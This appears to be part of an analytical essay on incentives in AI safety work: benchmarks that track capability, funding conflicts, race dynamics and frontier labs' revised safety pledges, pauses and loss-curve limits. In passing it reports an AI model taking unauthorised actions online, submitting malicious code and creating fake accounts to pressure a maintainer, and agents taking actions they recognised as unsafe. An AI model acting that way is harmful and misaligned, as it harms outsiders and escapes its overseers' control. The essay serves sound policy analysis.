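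The institute explained how it chose the projects but not how it would judge whether they had reduced risk. Judging this would be difficult, since much of this research concerns systems that do not exist yet. Funders can more easily count papers or look at scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models.

### When only one task is measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect whatever the test leaves out.

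In a simple version of their model, a worker spends t₁ hours on the measured task and t₂ on the other, and how tired the worker gets depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. The employer pays a bonus b for each hour's worth of measured output. If b is zero, the worker has no financial reason to prefer either task and may do some of both. If b is above zero, the worker earns b for every hour moved from the second task to the first, without getting more tired. A worker who cares only about pay will therefore move every hour, however small the bonus. One who takes pride in the second task will resist a small bonus but perhaps not a large one.

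Suppose a safety researcher has ten months. Each month spent on a benchmark raises the score by 2 points and reduces risk by 1 unit. Each month spent looking for failures that the benchmark misses adds no points but reduces risk by 3 units. A researcher rewarded for points will spend all ten months on the benchmark, which raises the score by 20 points and reduces risk by 10 units. A researcher on a fixed salary who divides the time equally will raise the score by only 10 points but reduce risk by 20 units, twice as much for the funder.

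Holmstrom and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well. A research grant resembles a fixed wage because the researcher keeps the money whatever the results. But the researcher will soon need another grant or a job, and the next committee will look at publications, so publishing is still rewarded. Fixed pay also relies on people doing some unmeasured work for its own sake, so it works much better with a sincere applicant than with one who adopted the safety label for the money.

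### How much of a safety score is capability

Ren and colleagues asked whether AI safety benchmarks measure safety, or whether their scores mostly rise as models become more capable. If a safety score rises whenever a developer trains a larger model, a capabilities researcher can report the higher score as a safety result.

The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that varied most from model to model, and used this sum as each model's capability score. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are the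 same, zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark (a higher score means safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 78% |
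| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four benchmarks in the table measure capability about as well as tests designed to do it. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. In the bottom rows, by contrast, more capable models did worse. They flattered users more and knew more about weapons, so the same larger model could look safer on ETHICS and more dangerous on WMDP.

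A researcher can sometimes choose between a measure that rewards capability and one that doesn't. Calibration, for example, means knowing how likely one's own answers are to be right. If one model is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure, and another is right 60% of the time and always says 60%, both are perfectly calibrated. But on yes-or-no questions their scores on a common measure, the Brier score, are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Among chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. The Brier score is reasonable for comparing two methods on the same model, but a researcher who uses it to compare different models can present a smarter model as a more self-aware one.

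Ren and colleagues blamed the confusion partly on researchers who describe capability work as safety to please grantmakers, and partly on a habit of treating anything by a well-known safety researcher as safety research. Both explanations are plausible, but the study compared benchmark scores, not grant applications, so it shows that researchers can present capability work as safety but not how many do.

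### What later studies found

One objection is that a benchmark can track capability and still measure something that matters. A model that gives fewer wrong answers about medicine will hurt fewer patients, whether it improved through safety research or through size. Ren and colleagues accept that such a property may be valuable, but argue that it will probably improve anyway as models grow, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't improve with scale. This is a good argument about which research to fund next, though it does little to reassure people who use current models.

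The correlation might also arise because rich developers can afford both larger models and more safety training, in which case some of the agreement between the two rankings would reflect real safety work. Ren and colleagues partly answer this objection, since TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 69.7% among base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. The weaker correlations for jailbreaks and Discrim-Eval could be due to chance, because with 26 independent models, chance alone would produce a correlation above about 39% or below about -39% one time in twenty.

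*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. It supported the earlier result, finding that safety benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more closely related to capability than to one another. For example, a question in BBQ, a popular bias test, might describe a man and a woman who go to the gym together and ask which of them is strong, although the text does not say. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

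Benchmarks that supposedly measured the same kind of safety often disagreed. Desai and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of bad design, because "safety" may cover several unrelated qualities. Benchmarks that used an AI model as the judge resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did, so a researcher's choice of test format can change which models look safe.

Refusal scores were an exception to the link between safety scores and capability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a researcher can raise a refusal score by making a model refuse more of everything. Ren and colleagues recommend benchmarks that do not track capability, but this example suggests that those can also reward the wrong work.

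Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found an extreme case among tests for AI agents. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Slightly over half the records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models tested. The audit also shows that small samples can mislead. Across the first nine models, the ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of 85% with general knowledge, but across 20 models it was only 16%.

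Reviews of safety benchmarks suggest that their scores leave out a lot. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that researchers had defined in advance. Only 36 distinguished minor harms from serious ones. Even an honestly obtained score may be a poor measure of real harm, because some dangerous requests are much more common than others. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in several studies agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. A researcher could therefore publish a higher score by improving agents' ability to recognise unsafe actions, without making them less likely to take those actions.

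### From the paper to the job

A published paper then counts towards the next position. MATS, a programme that trains people for careers in AI safety, has a stream run by Coefficient Giving's staff. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists relevant research papers, earlier mentorship programmes and work at a safety organisation among the qualifications sought, as well as general skills such as critical thinking and good judgement. These are sensible criteria, but the papers, programmes and jobs mainly show that somebody in the field has accepted the candidate before, so early success with the safety label makes later success easier. If the first paper improved results on a benchmark that tracks capability, it may still be mistaken for safety work in later applications, without anybody having been dishonest.

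### Access, jobs and donations

Researchers also depend on the companies whose products they study. Outsiders can pay to use a released model, but they need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased one. Experiments can be expensive, and the Alignment Project offers computing credits as well as money. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. These companies are also among the most likely employers of doctoral students in the field, and a student who hopes to receive shares in one of them has a reason not to write a paper that embarrasses it.

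Donations could soon matter more than grants. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be 28 times the budget of Open Philanthropy's call. Other employees may also give large sums once they can sell more of their shares. The company has also committed 5% of its shares to a charitable fund, subject to shareholders' approval, though the example it gives of the fund's use in *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) is helping workers affected by AI.

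Some of this money may go to organisations that evaluate Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety framework, as saying that employees "could be a major source of donations" for potential outside reviewers. The framework requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. A charity that relies on donations from Anthropic's staff might own no shares, but its income would still rise and fall with the share price.

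Organisations differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their employees. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large developers. The Center for AI Safety, where Ren and several co-authors worked, has no published policy on gifts from developers' employees. Transformer also has an interest in the subject, as it discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

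Donors could change the field without coordinating. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's employees share friends, information, advisers and a stake in the company, so their separate choices will favour similar groups. The post also gives reasons to doubt this, including that government funding is growing and that employees of drug companies often donate to the industry's critics. The head of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests. But a funder might also refuse because it disagrees with the group's strategy, and an outsider could not tell from the refusal alone which reason applied.

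### Whether the ties change what researchers find

Company money can distort a field without changing any researcher's opinion. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds honest scientists who already hold views it likes. Suppose 50 researchers think current safety tests are adequate, 50 think they are inadequate, and each publishes one paper a year. A company then gives grants to 20 researchers in the first group, which lets them publish three papers each. The first group now publishes 90 papers a year and the second 50, so a legislator who counts papers will think that 64% of experts consider the tests adequate.

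Evidence from other fields suggests that this, or something worse, happens. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a review which found that nutrition studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half the work in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, and that most of it did not disclose them. Researchers with such ties were less likely to study the effects of a platform's overall design, the part the company controls.

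In AI safety, the evidence is more about which topics researchers choose than what they conclude. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers from five AI companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that arise once models are in use, such as bias. They might be avoiding research that would make their products look bad. But a company sincerely worried about catastrophe would also study alignment, so the pattern fits both motives.

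Disclosure is inconsistent here too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a prominent paper on AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had not declared their positions at companies that regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. Researchers can also lose their jobs over criticism. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recall that Google dismissed Timnit Gebru in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, although Google maintained that she had resigned.

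Researchers with ties to AI companies do sometimes criticize the industry. One group showed that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, mostly reflects reasoning. One of its members acknowledges support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and several others worked at Microsoft. But their criticism applied to the whole industry, which is safer than accusing one sponsor.

The Alignment Project could provide a better test because it turned down 41 of its 101 shortlisted proposals, and those applicants had passed the same first assessment as the winners. Someone could follow both groups for five years and compare how often they criticise the companies that paid for the grants. If the winners became noticeably less critical, the money would be a likely cause, though reviewers might have preferred less critical applicants in the first place.

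### When the label was a handicap

Ten years ago, researchers often had an incentive to avoid the safety label. In 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A young scientist who wanted a university post had reason to keep such worries private, or to describe the same work as research on robustness. People who called their work AI safety anyway were probably sincere, because they had little to gain from it. Now that the label attracts money, it is weaker evidence of a person's motives.

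Safety funding also attracts people the field could not reach before. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had seen many researchers switch to safety and do valuable work. The Alignment Project's first grants went to economists, mathematicians and physicists. Among them were Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information shape behaviour and had little need of AI safety to build their reputations.

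Suppose a field grows from 20 researchers to 200, and the number doing useful work rises from 16 to 60. The useful share has fallen from 80% to 30%, but almost four times as many people are doing useful work. Whether the growth was worth funding depends on how well funders can find those 60. A funder that relies on benchmark scores may instead give the next round of grants to researchers who are good at raising their scores.

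## What happened when safety promises became expensive

Describing a project as AI safety takes a researcher little more effort than rewriting an application. But a frontier developer that promises to wait until a model is safe may have to give up its lead, and it has more to lose by waiting as its rivals get closer.

### How rivals raise the price of caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

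Suppose everyone knows that the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team, and that enmity, e, is 1, so the second team gets nothing if the leader succeeds. If the leader chooses a caution of 0.5, the second team can win by choosing just under 0.3. That gives it almost a 30% chance of a safe win, which is better than nothing. To stay ahead, the leader has to reduce its caution to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With less enmity, the second team has less reason to overtake. In general, the most caution the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

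| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |

Adding teams raises the risk of disaster because it narrows the gap in ability between the best two. If each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 1, that gap averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five. With e at 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other, because a team that knows it is just behind also knows that a small cut in caution would put it ahead.

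Some of these assumptions fit AI companies well. Caution takes time, and Amodei describes a race in which American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The assumption of a single prize fits less well, since several companies earn billions from models that are not the best. It would fit better if the first company whose AI can build its own successors kept its lead permanently. The model also leaves out laws, reputations and agreements, which can all reward caution. But the model's teams bear all the harm of a disaster, while shareholders can lose only what they invested, so a real company may be less careful than the model predicts.

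Enmity between companies can simply mean distrust. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), used rough odds to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance when a rival does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is valid, but staff at every company can believe their own employer is the safer one to lead, and Zarkesh's letter described how easily they come to believe it. If every company acts on that belief, they all race, even if each would prefer that everyone slow down.

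### How the wording changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic said it might loosen these limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. A revision in October 2024 added a wider exception, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

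The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause development even if rivals did not. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now says it will delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

In the race model, a company with a large lead has the least to lose from caution, so Anthropic kept the promise for the situation in which it would be easiest to keep. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is leading, and it can plausibly say that it isn't when several companies are within a few months of one another.

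Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while its competitors carried on. The company also said that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that no single company could meet some of the strictest security requirements, and that Washington had turned against regulation.

The point about competitors matches the race model's prediction, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. It seems to have expected other companies or governments to follow its example before the promise became expensive. Unclear tests could equally be a reason for more caution. In August OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level, whereas Anthropic had cited the same kind of uncertainty as a reason to loosen its promise.

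Defenders of the revision also argue that a voluntary policy can prepare the way for a law even if the company later changes it. The state laws on safety frameworks support this argument, but they do not require companies to include a promise to pause.

Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, blamed the companies for the race they now cite as an excuse. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that he told Axios the race might not have escalated if they "had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law". His criticism fits OpenAI, Google and Meta, which opposed California's SB 1047, better than it fits Anthropic, which cautiously supported the amended bill.

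OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their safeguards depend on what rivals do.

| Policy | When the company may do less | What it must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
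| Anthropic, February 2026 | It is not leading, or does not consider the risk significant | Publish risk reports; get the board's and the Trust's approval if it relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models |

Google DeepMind's reason was that its safeguards would protect society only if every relevant organisation provided similar protection. This is true of some dangers. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second company's refusal protects few people. The argument is poor for a model that might escape its developer's control, because each careless developer adds another chance of escape.

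Conditional promises can help if they encourage companies to be careful together. Suppose three developers each promise to keep their safeguards as long as the other two do. None of them loses ground to the others by being careful, so all three may keep their word. But if the promises also allow them to respond to outside companies, and a fourth company releases a careless model, all three can drop their safeguards without breaking a promise. OpenAI's clause limits the damage a little because it requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay stronger than the careless company's. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 10 on some scale and the careless company's rated 2, OpenAI could go down to 3.

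### Whether Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier

Critics have also accused Anthropic of breaking a promise that it may never have made. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds AI safety research, got the impression from a conversation with Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and advertised it as better than competing models on standard tests, people who had heard the same thing felt misled. Defenders answered that the company had never published such a commitment.

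Zarkesh recalls a plan to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and an Anthropic employee had told a LessWrong commenter something similar by March 2023. These accounts make it likely that this was Anthropic's plan and that it told people so, but neither shows that it made a public promise.

A company can easily abandon a commitment it only implied. Nobody can point to a sentence it has broken, so it has almost no chance of being caught, and its executives may sincerely remember being vaguer than their listeners remember. Yet researchers and funders may have chosen Anthropic because of what they heard. Critics could at least compare the written pledge to pause with the text that replaced it.

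### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to about a dozen large technology and finance companies and about 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use.

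Anthropic gave up whatever the general public would have paid for the model, but only nine weeks later it released a comparable one, Claude Fable 5, with additional safeguards. Meanwhile, it could show its best model to some of the world's largest buyers of software, and everyone else learned from the announcement how capable the model was. If the company was short of computing power, it might have had to ration such a large model anyway.

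In 2019, OpenAI called its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full, then published it in stages over the rest of the year. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Amodei led the team that built GPT-2 and that Jack Clark, now also at Anthropic, argued publicly for holding it back. Some researchers dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt. GPT-2 was not a product, so OpenAI lost no sales by waiting.

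A company that was only pretending to care about safety could also have withheld Mythos Preview for a few weeks, because the attention might have been worth more than the lost sales. But it would have had less reason to let its partners' security teams use the model, since they would soon have noticed if the danger was exaggerated. Anthropic's decision to withhold the model from the public while giving those teams access is therefore good evidence that it was dangerous in the way Anthropic described, but weaker evidence of how long Anthropic would hold back a model it could sell to everyone.

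### The pauses of the summer

After OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic became the second major lab to disclose one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved some teams to security work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work.

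The pauses delayed both companies' work, and Anthropic's exit criteria made resuming work depend on a result rather than a date, although the company judged the result itself. But a developer that cared only about money might also have stopped after its models attacked outsiders, because another attack could have brought lawsuits or a government order. The pauses show that the companies took the incidents seriously, but they are weaker evidence of how either would behave without an incident.

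### The delay of November

Anthropic's delay of its next model is a better test, because Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January and said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not good enough by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one frontier model until it had done more tests.

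Amodei's footnotes make the delay look smaller. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not stop its smaller experiments, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The pause in releases was also well timed commercially. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers already had a new model when *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the pause three weeks later.

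Other circumstances also made it easier for Anthropic to wait. It had just raised $81 billion. RogerDearnaley noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. In the race model, caution hurts a company because it falls behind its rivals, but if both companies lose six weeks, the gap between them does not change. Anthropic also had a reputation to repair. Nolan reported that, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab.

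One commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether the delay might be safetywashing. Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one generation of models and planned to spend the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Nothing Anthropic published rules this out, since outsiders do not know when it originally meant to start. Another commenter replied that an insider would expose such an obvious trick.

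That reply is more convincing about the transfer of staff than about the timing of the training run. If Anthropic had only claimed to move more than 100 people off building models, those people and their former colleagues would know, and the company would need them to keep quiet. Far fewer employees may know when a training run was really due to begin. But Anthropic could quietly move the transferred staff back after a few months, so a fair judgement of the transfer will depend on where they are working next year.

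*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, estimates how much safer the six-week delay makes the public. The project forecasts AI progress and wants a much longer international slowdown. In its model, the delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive two to three days later. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

In the same model, Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one has a larger effect than a pretraining delay. If the company kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The lost time adds up because the wait applies to each new model, whereas a pretraining delay happens once and research continues during it.

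These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland's group had already recommended waiting periods when Anthropic adopted one. Still, the estimates show that how much a measure sets a company back can be a poor guide to how much it helps the public, since a rival could gain six weeks on Anthropic while the world gained only three days.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November OpenAI gave up some secrecy, rather than time, by publishing the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. A model that typically gives the correct token a 50% chance has a loss of about 0.69, while one that typically gives it a 90% chance has a loss of about 0.11.

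Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent. He proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. In the race model, telling rivals how close they are makes everyone less careful, so publication on its own could do harm. The model does not include the possibility of a limit that every company kept. If publication led to one, it could still reduce the danger.

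The figures also made OpenAI look good. They covered 13 models, including an internal one better than anything OpenAI had released, tested on code that the company had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as evidence that pretraining was still producing gains. At the time, OpenAI was trying to raise money from hesitant investors.

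A company's willingness to publish a loss curve is therefore evidence of how well its research is going, not of how careful it is. A careless company with the same results could have published them and profited, while a careful company that had made no progress for a year would have had more to lose by publishing. Accepting a limit would be better evidence of caution, but OpenAI did not announce one for itself.

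A badly designed limit could also hurt a rival. Davidmanheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 1.4 on a word. The model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.4 per token, while the one that splits it in two has 0.7. A simple limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic first. OpenAI does not seem to have intended this, since Pachocki listed comparison between companies as a difficulty.

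### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published its own loss curve twelve days later, after Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) had urged it and Google to do so. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) said he was responding "in kind" and agreed that developers needed shared measures. But he did not think loss alone should determine when a company has to stop.

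Pretraining loss doesn't measure anything a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports two examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic scored their overall ability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

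Kaplan also warned that companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a stage he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

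Anthropic had an interest in making these objections, since a simple limit would have stopped it first. But people without that interest agree that companies could cheat such a limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any test text containing a Z. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might not agree on whether an unusual choice of training data was cheating.

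Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so progress could catch up very quickly if somebody broke or relaxed the limit. They would still like developers to adopt a limit, provided a reasonable third party enforced it, because a flawed standard can improve over time. Both companies have so far accepted the easy part, publishing a curve, but neither has accepted a number at which it would have to stop.

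### What spread from company to company

Amodei argues that Anthropic's example makes the whole industry safer. The events of the past three years allow a rough check.

| Practice | Order of events | Did the expensive part spread? | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 | At first, on paper; four developers later weakened their pledges to pause | The Seoul summit, then state laws |
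| Exceptions for careless rivals | Anthropic in October 2024, Google DeepMind in February 2025, OpenAI in April 2025 | The exceptions made safety cheaper | The same competitive pressure on all three |
| Release to selected users first | OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic in April 2026, OpenAI in June 2026 | Yes, for limited periods | A government request in OpenAI's second case |
| Pauses in training | OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026 | Yes, for weeks | Each company's own incidents |
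| Published loss curves | OpenAI on 22 November 2026, Anthropic on 4 December | There was little expense to spread | None as convincing as imitation |

Safety frameworks are the best evidence of Anthropic's influence, because it published the first one before any government asked for it and OpenAI followed within three months. But companies kept the frameworks and dropped their promises to pause. One company after another also added exceptions that apply when a rival is careless. That looks more like a race to the bottom, although competition could have led each company to the same clause without copying.

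The loss curves are the clearest example of imitation. A competitor published first, a commentator asked Anthropic to follow, and Anthropic did so in less than two weeks. In Amodei's account, by contrast, rivals lose job candidates until they change. Public challenges may therefore work faster than recruitment when a practice is easy to adopt and anyone can see who has not adopted it.

Methods that improve the product spread more easily still. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations about "constitutional AI", Anthropic's way of training a model to follow written principles. OpenAI later trained models to reason about its own written specification. A company that can state what its model should do can sell the model to businesses more easily, so such a method would probably have spread even if nobody had worried about catastrophe. The two companies also likely developed their methods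 independently, since researchers at both were trying to control similar models.

An assessment of Anthropic's influence also has to count its presence in the race. Amodei concedes that its example has more influence if it leads, and that leading makes the whole field move faster. In the race model, with e at 1, going from four teams to five reduces the winner's average caution from 0.20 to about 0.17. Anthropic's example would have to raise everyone's caution by a fifth to offset its own entry. These numbers depend on the model's crude assumptions, but they illustrate why copying a document may not be enough to make up for the added competition.

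In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same objection without the mathematics. He argues that if Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate, persuading rivals to match them is not worth also persuading those rivals to race faster. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this works to some extent. They disagree mainly about how dangerous a careful developer still is. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, which would make spreading those choices worth some acceleration.

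Rivals' response to the 14-day wait could provide better evidence than anything in the table, because no law requires the wait and it does nothing to improve a product. A rival that adopted it before Congress acted, and without an accident of its own, would be copying the expensive part of a safety practice. Anthropic announced the wait on 30 November, so its rivals have had little time to respond.

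## Outside checks and penalties that make pretence costly

Rivals have copied Anthropic's documents more readily than its sacrifices, so imitation alone will not keep a developer honest. Under the earlier formula, a developer gains by pretending when real safety work costs more than the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss. The chance of being caught depends heavily on what the developer is hiding. The penalty depends on which law applies, because California's fines are small for a frontier developer and the European Union's can be very large.

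### Who checks the developers

| Checker | Who chooses and pays it | What it may see | Whether it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's index | The institute | Public documents and companies' survey answers | Yes |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The government, though developers decide how much access to give | Models, often before release | Yes, though it keeps some findings confidential |
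| Auditors under the White House Accord | The developer | Whatever the contract allows | Their findings go to a committee of the developer's board |
| METR, inside Anthropic | Anthropic chooses it, but METR takes no money from AI companies | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Yes, apart from redactions |

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Seven academics and campaigners set the grades, using 37 indicators.

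Such a panel will almost certainly notice when a company deletes a pledge, because both versions are public. It can also compare what executives say with how their companies behave in the market and towards legislators. The Future of Life Institute reports that the two differed at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. But the panel cannot see whether a safety team gets the computing power it asks for. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't cover the break-in at Hugging Face and the pauses that followed. The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed or is the average of an A and an F.

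Government testers can examine the model itself. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 without its usual cyber safeguards when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute made the incident public, and it was one of two incidents that led Anthropic to pause some training. A government test can therefore have expensive consequences, even though the institute relies on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release.

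The auditors that developers hire under the Accord could in principle see much more, but there is little of their work to judge yet.

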